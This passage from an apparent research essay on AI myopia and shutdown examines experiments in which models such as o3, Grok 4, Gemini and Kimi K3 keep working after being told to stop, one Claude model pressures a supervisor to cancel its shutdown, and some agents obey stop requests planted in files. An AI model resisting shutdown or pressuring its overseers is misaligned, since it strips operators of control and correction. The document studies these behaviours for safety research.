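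evhub hoped that overseers could verify myopia by looking inside a model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues made some progress towards this by tracing Qwen3-4B's preference between sooner and later results to its middle and upper layers. By changing the activity there, they raised the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. But stronger changes degraded the model's writing, and the same layers also carried unrelated information. Shifting a preference in this way is also much easier than confirming that a model gives the future no weight at all.

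These choices involve hypothetical money, and a model may make them by copying the advice that people give. They don't measure whether the model would accept a lower score now to improve a later one. Still, they provide no evidence that ordinary training drives a model's discount factor towards 0.

### Shutdown before the task is finished

The shutdown experiments test more directly whether models try to avoid being stopped. Thorstad describes one from *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish. Thirteen models received a series of maths problems and, partway through, a warning that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

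Instructions greatly affected how often models resisted shutdown. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt said to comply even if this interfered with its task, but only 2% of the time when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence about catastrophic cases, because the experiment used only one task, which involved no serious harm. He also points out that most of the difficulty came from one of the thirteen models. That is true of the tests with instructions to comply, but without those instructions all three of the most capable models usually resisted.

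Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately took the step that would shut it down. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports results from 1,000 trials for each condition in the table below.

| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
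| Instruction to comply with shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over the task, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Request arrives after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% is partly due to the strict measure, which also counted a model as non-compliant if it first tried to submit its answers early. In the trials with the simple instruction to comply, Gemini's written reasoning after every failure mentioned finding a way to finish the task or save its progress. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The team does not claim that its instructions would work in other settings.

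The team concluded that the models were unsure which of two instructions took priority, and that the experiment provides little evidence of a drive to survive. One commenter disagreed. He thought a model may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with its task but usually give more weight to an explicit order. Developers could then fix each known case with an instruction, but they would miss others, and the underlying reasoning might grow stronger as they train models on longer tasks.

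Another commenter replied that it matters whether a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its present task or because training has made it preserve itself in general. He thought the first explanation accounted for all the results. The first commenter saw no real difference, since a model that reasons this way about one task only has to generalize that reasoning to others.

The difference matters for the argument from myopia because a short horizon could remove a general wish to keep running but would leave the motive to finish the present task.

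The results also suggest that these models show deference rather than indifference. They complied with shutdown much more often when they were instructed to give it priority over the task. An indifferent agent would not need that instruction, because it has no stake in whether it is shut down. With the instruction, the models seem to rank the operator's order above the task that shutdown would interrupt.

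### Requests that a model can check

*ShutdownMod* covers a wider range of tasks. It inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents at work and asked a model to respond as if it were the agent. The recordings came from two sets of software tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding assistants. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

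The researchers ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

Before adding the signature, the researchers ran a smaller set of tests in which models could not check who was asking them to stop. They also hid such requests in files and other data that the agent read while working. A model should ignore those hidden requests, because anyone could have planted them. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

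| Model | Failed to comply, signature available | Failed to comply, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

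Fable 5's failure rate fell from 23% to zero. Its earlier failures may have been due more to uncertainty about the request than to resistance to stopping. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a low failure rate without the signature, but it also stopped for most of the planted requests. An agent that stops for anyone who tells it to is easy to sabotage, so a low failure rate is desirable only if the agent can tell its operators from other people.

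Doubt does not explain every failure to stop, since 61% of the failures on SWE-chat came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was valid. A separate AI model classified the reasons that models gave for not stopping. In 26% of the failures on SWE-bench, 27% on Terminal-Bench and 34% on SWE-chat, the reason given was that the task came first or was nearly finished. When a warning told Kimi K3 that it had used 95% of its token budget and should stop, it treated the warning as a reason to finish faster.

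These explanations may not be the real causes. In about half of the SWE-bench failures, the model gave no reason. Some failures were also milder than "resistance" suggests. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. The researchers also blocked all the commands the models issued, so they measured only the immediate response to a request.

The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Two other AI models judged how likely the benchmark transcripts were to come from an evaluation, giving average scores of about 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. SWE-chat scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave to transcripts from real use. Failure rates on SWE-chat may therefore be a better guide to ordinary coding work.

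### Replacement and new goals

An agent may accept being stopped but object to having its goal changed. The DeepMind experiment came closest to testing this with a warning that a newer model would replace the current one, and the warning made no difference to compliance. Thorstad also describes an Anthropic experiment with a different result, in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and tried to pressure him into cancelling the shutdown.

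The two experiments differ in so many ways that it is unclear why their results differed. The models in the DeepMind experiment were told that shutdown took priority, so the 100% result shows that they obeyed a clear order but not what they would have done without one. Neither experiment included an offer to give a model a new goal and keep it running, like the one the stamp collector's operators made.

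*ShutdownMod* has a related gap, because its models were pursuing only the tasks they were given. A goal acquired in training might give a model a stronger reason to resist, and that reason might last beyond the task. *ShutdownMod* also tests only what models do after a request arrives, so a model that persuaded its operators never to send one would get a perfect score.

### A horizon that includes the task

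Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing a report at 5 p.m., and its operator asks it to stop at 3 p.m. or at 6 p.m.

| Agent's horizon | Loss from stopping at 3 p.m. | Loss from stopping at 6 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| The present minute | None | None |
| The end of the report | 10 | None |
| The next year | 10, and the rewards for later work | The rewards for later work |

The agent in the second row has a reason to resist at 3 p.m., as the cleaning robot did when its engineers came at noon. The agent in the first row doesn't, but it also has no reason to write the report unless someone rewards each minute's work separately.

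The DeepMind results fit the second row because Gemini usually failed to comply while it still had answers to submit, and always complied once it had finished. This does not show that Gemini is myopic, since a far-sighted model that follows instructions would do the same. But the resistance came before the task ended, so a horizon ending with the task would not have prevented it.

If models resist stopping because their work is unfinished, they should also be more willing to stop when finishing no longer matters. One of the six requests in *ShutdownMod* said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. Models failed to comply with this request least often on all three sets of recordings. On SWE-chat, the failure rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop.

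The motive might also grow as the work nears completion. If the agent has a 50% chance of finishing the report when it starts, stopping then lowers its expected reward by 5. By 4.50 p.m., when the chance may be 95%, stopping lowers it by 9.5. The evidence for this pattern is mixed. On SWE-bench, failures rose over the course of the recordings from 0.3% to 1.2%, and from 1.6% to 6.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On Terminal-Bench, they peaked near the middle at 4.5% and fell to 1.9% by the end, partly because Qwen treated the requests with less suspicion. On SWE-chat, they stayed about level.

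If a task takes ten minutes, operators can often avoid the problem by waiting for the agent to finish. Waiting is less practical if the task takes a week, and the agent can do much more harm in that time. If developers score the week's work as a whole, even an agent that cares only about the present episode has a reason to avoid being stopped before the week is over.
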